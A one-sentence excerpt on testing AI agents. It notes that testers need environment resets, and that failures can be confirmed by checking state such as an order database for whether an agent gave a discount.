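Testers need resets again when they test agents, but failures are also easier to confirm because a tester can, for example, check the order database to see whether the agent gave a discount.
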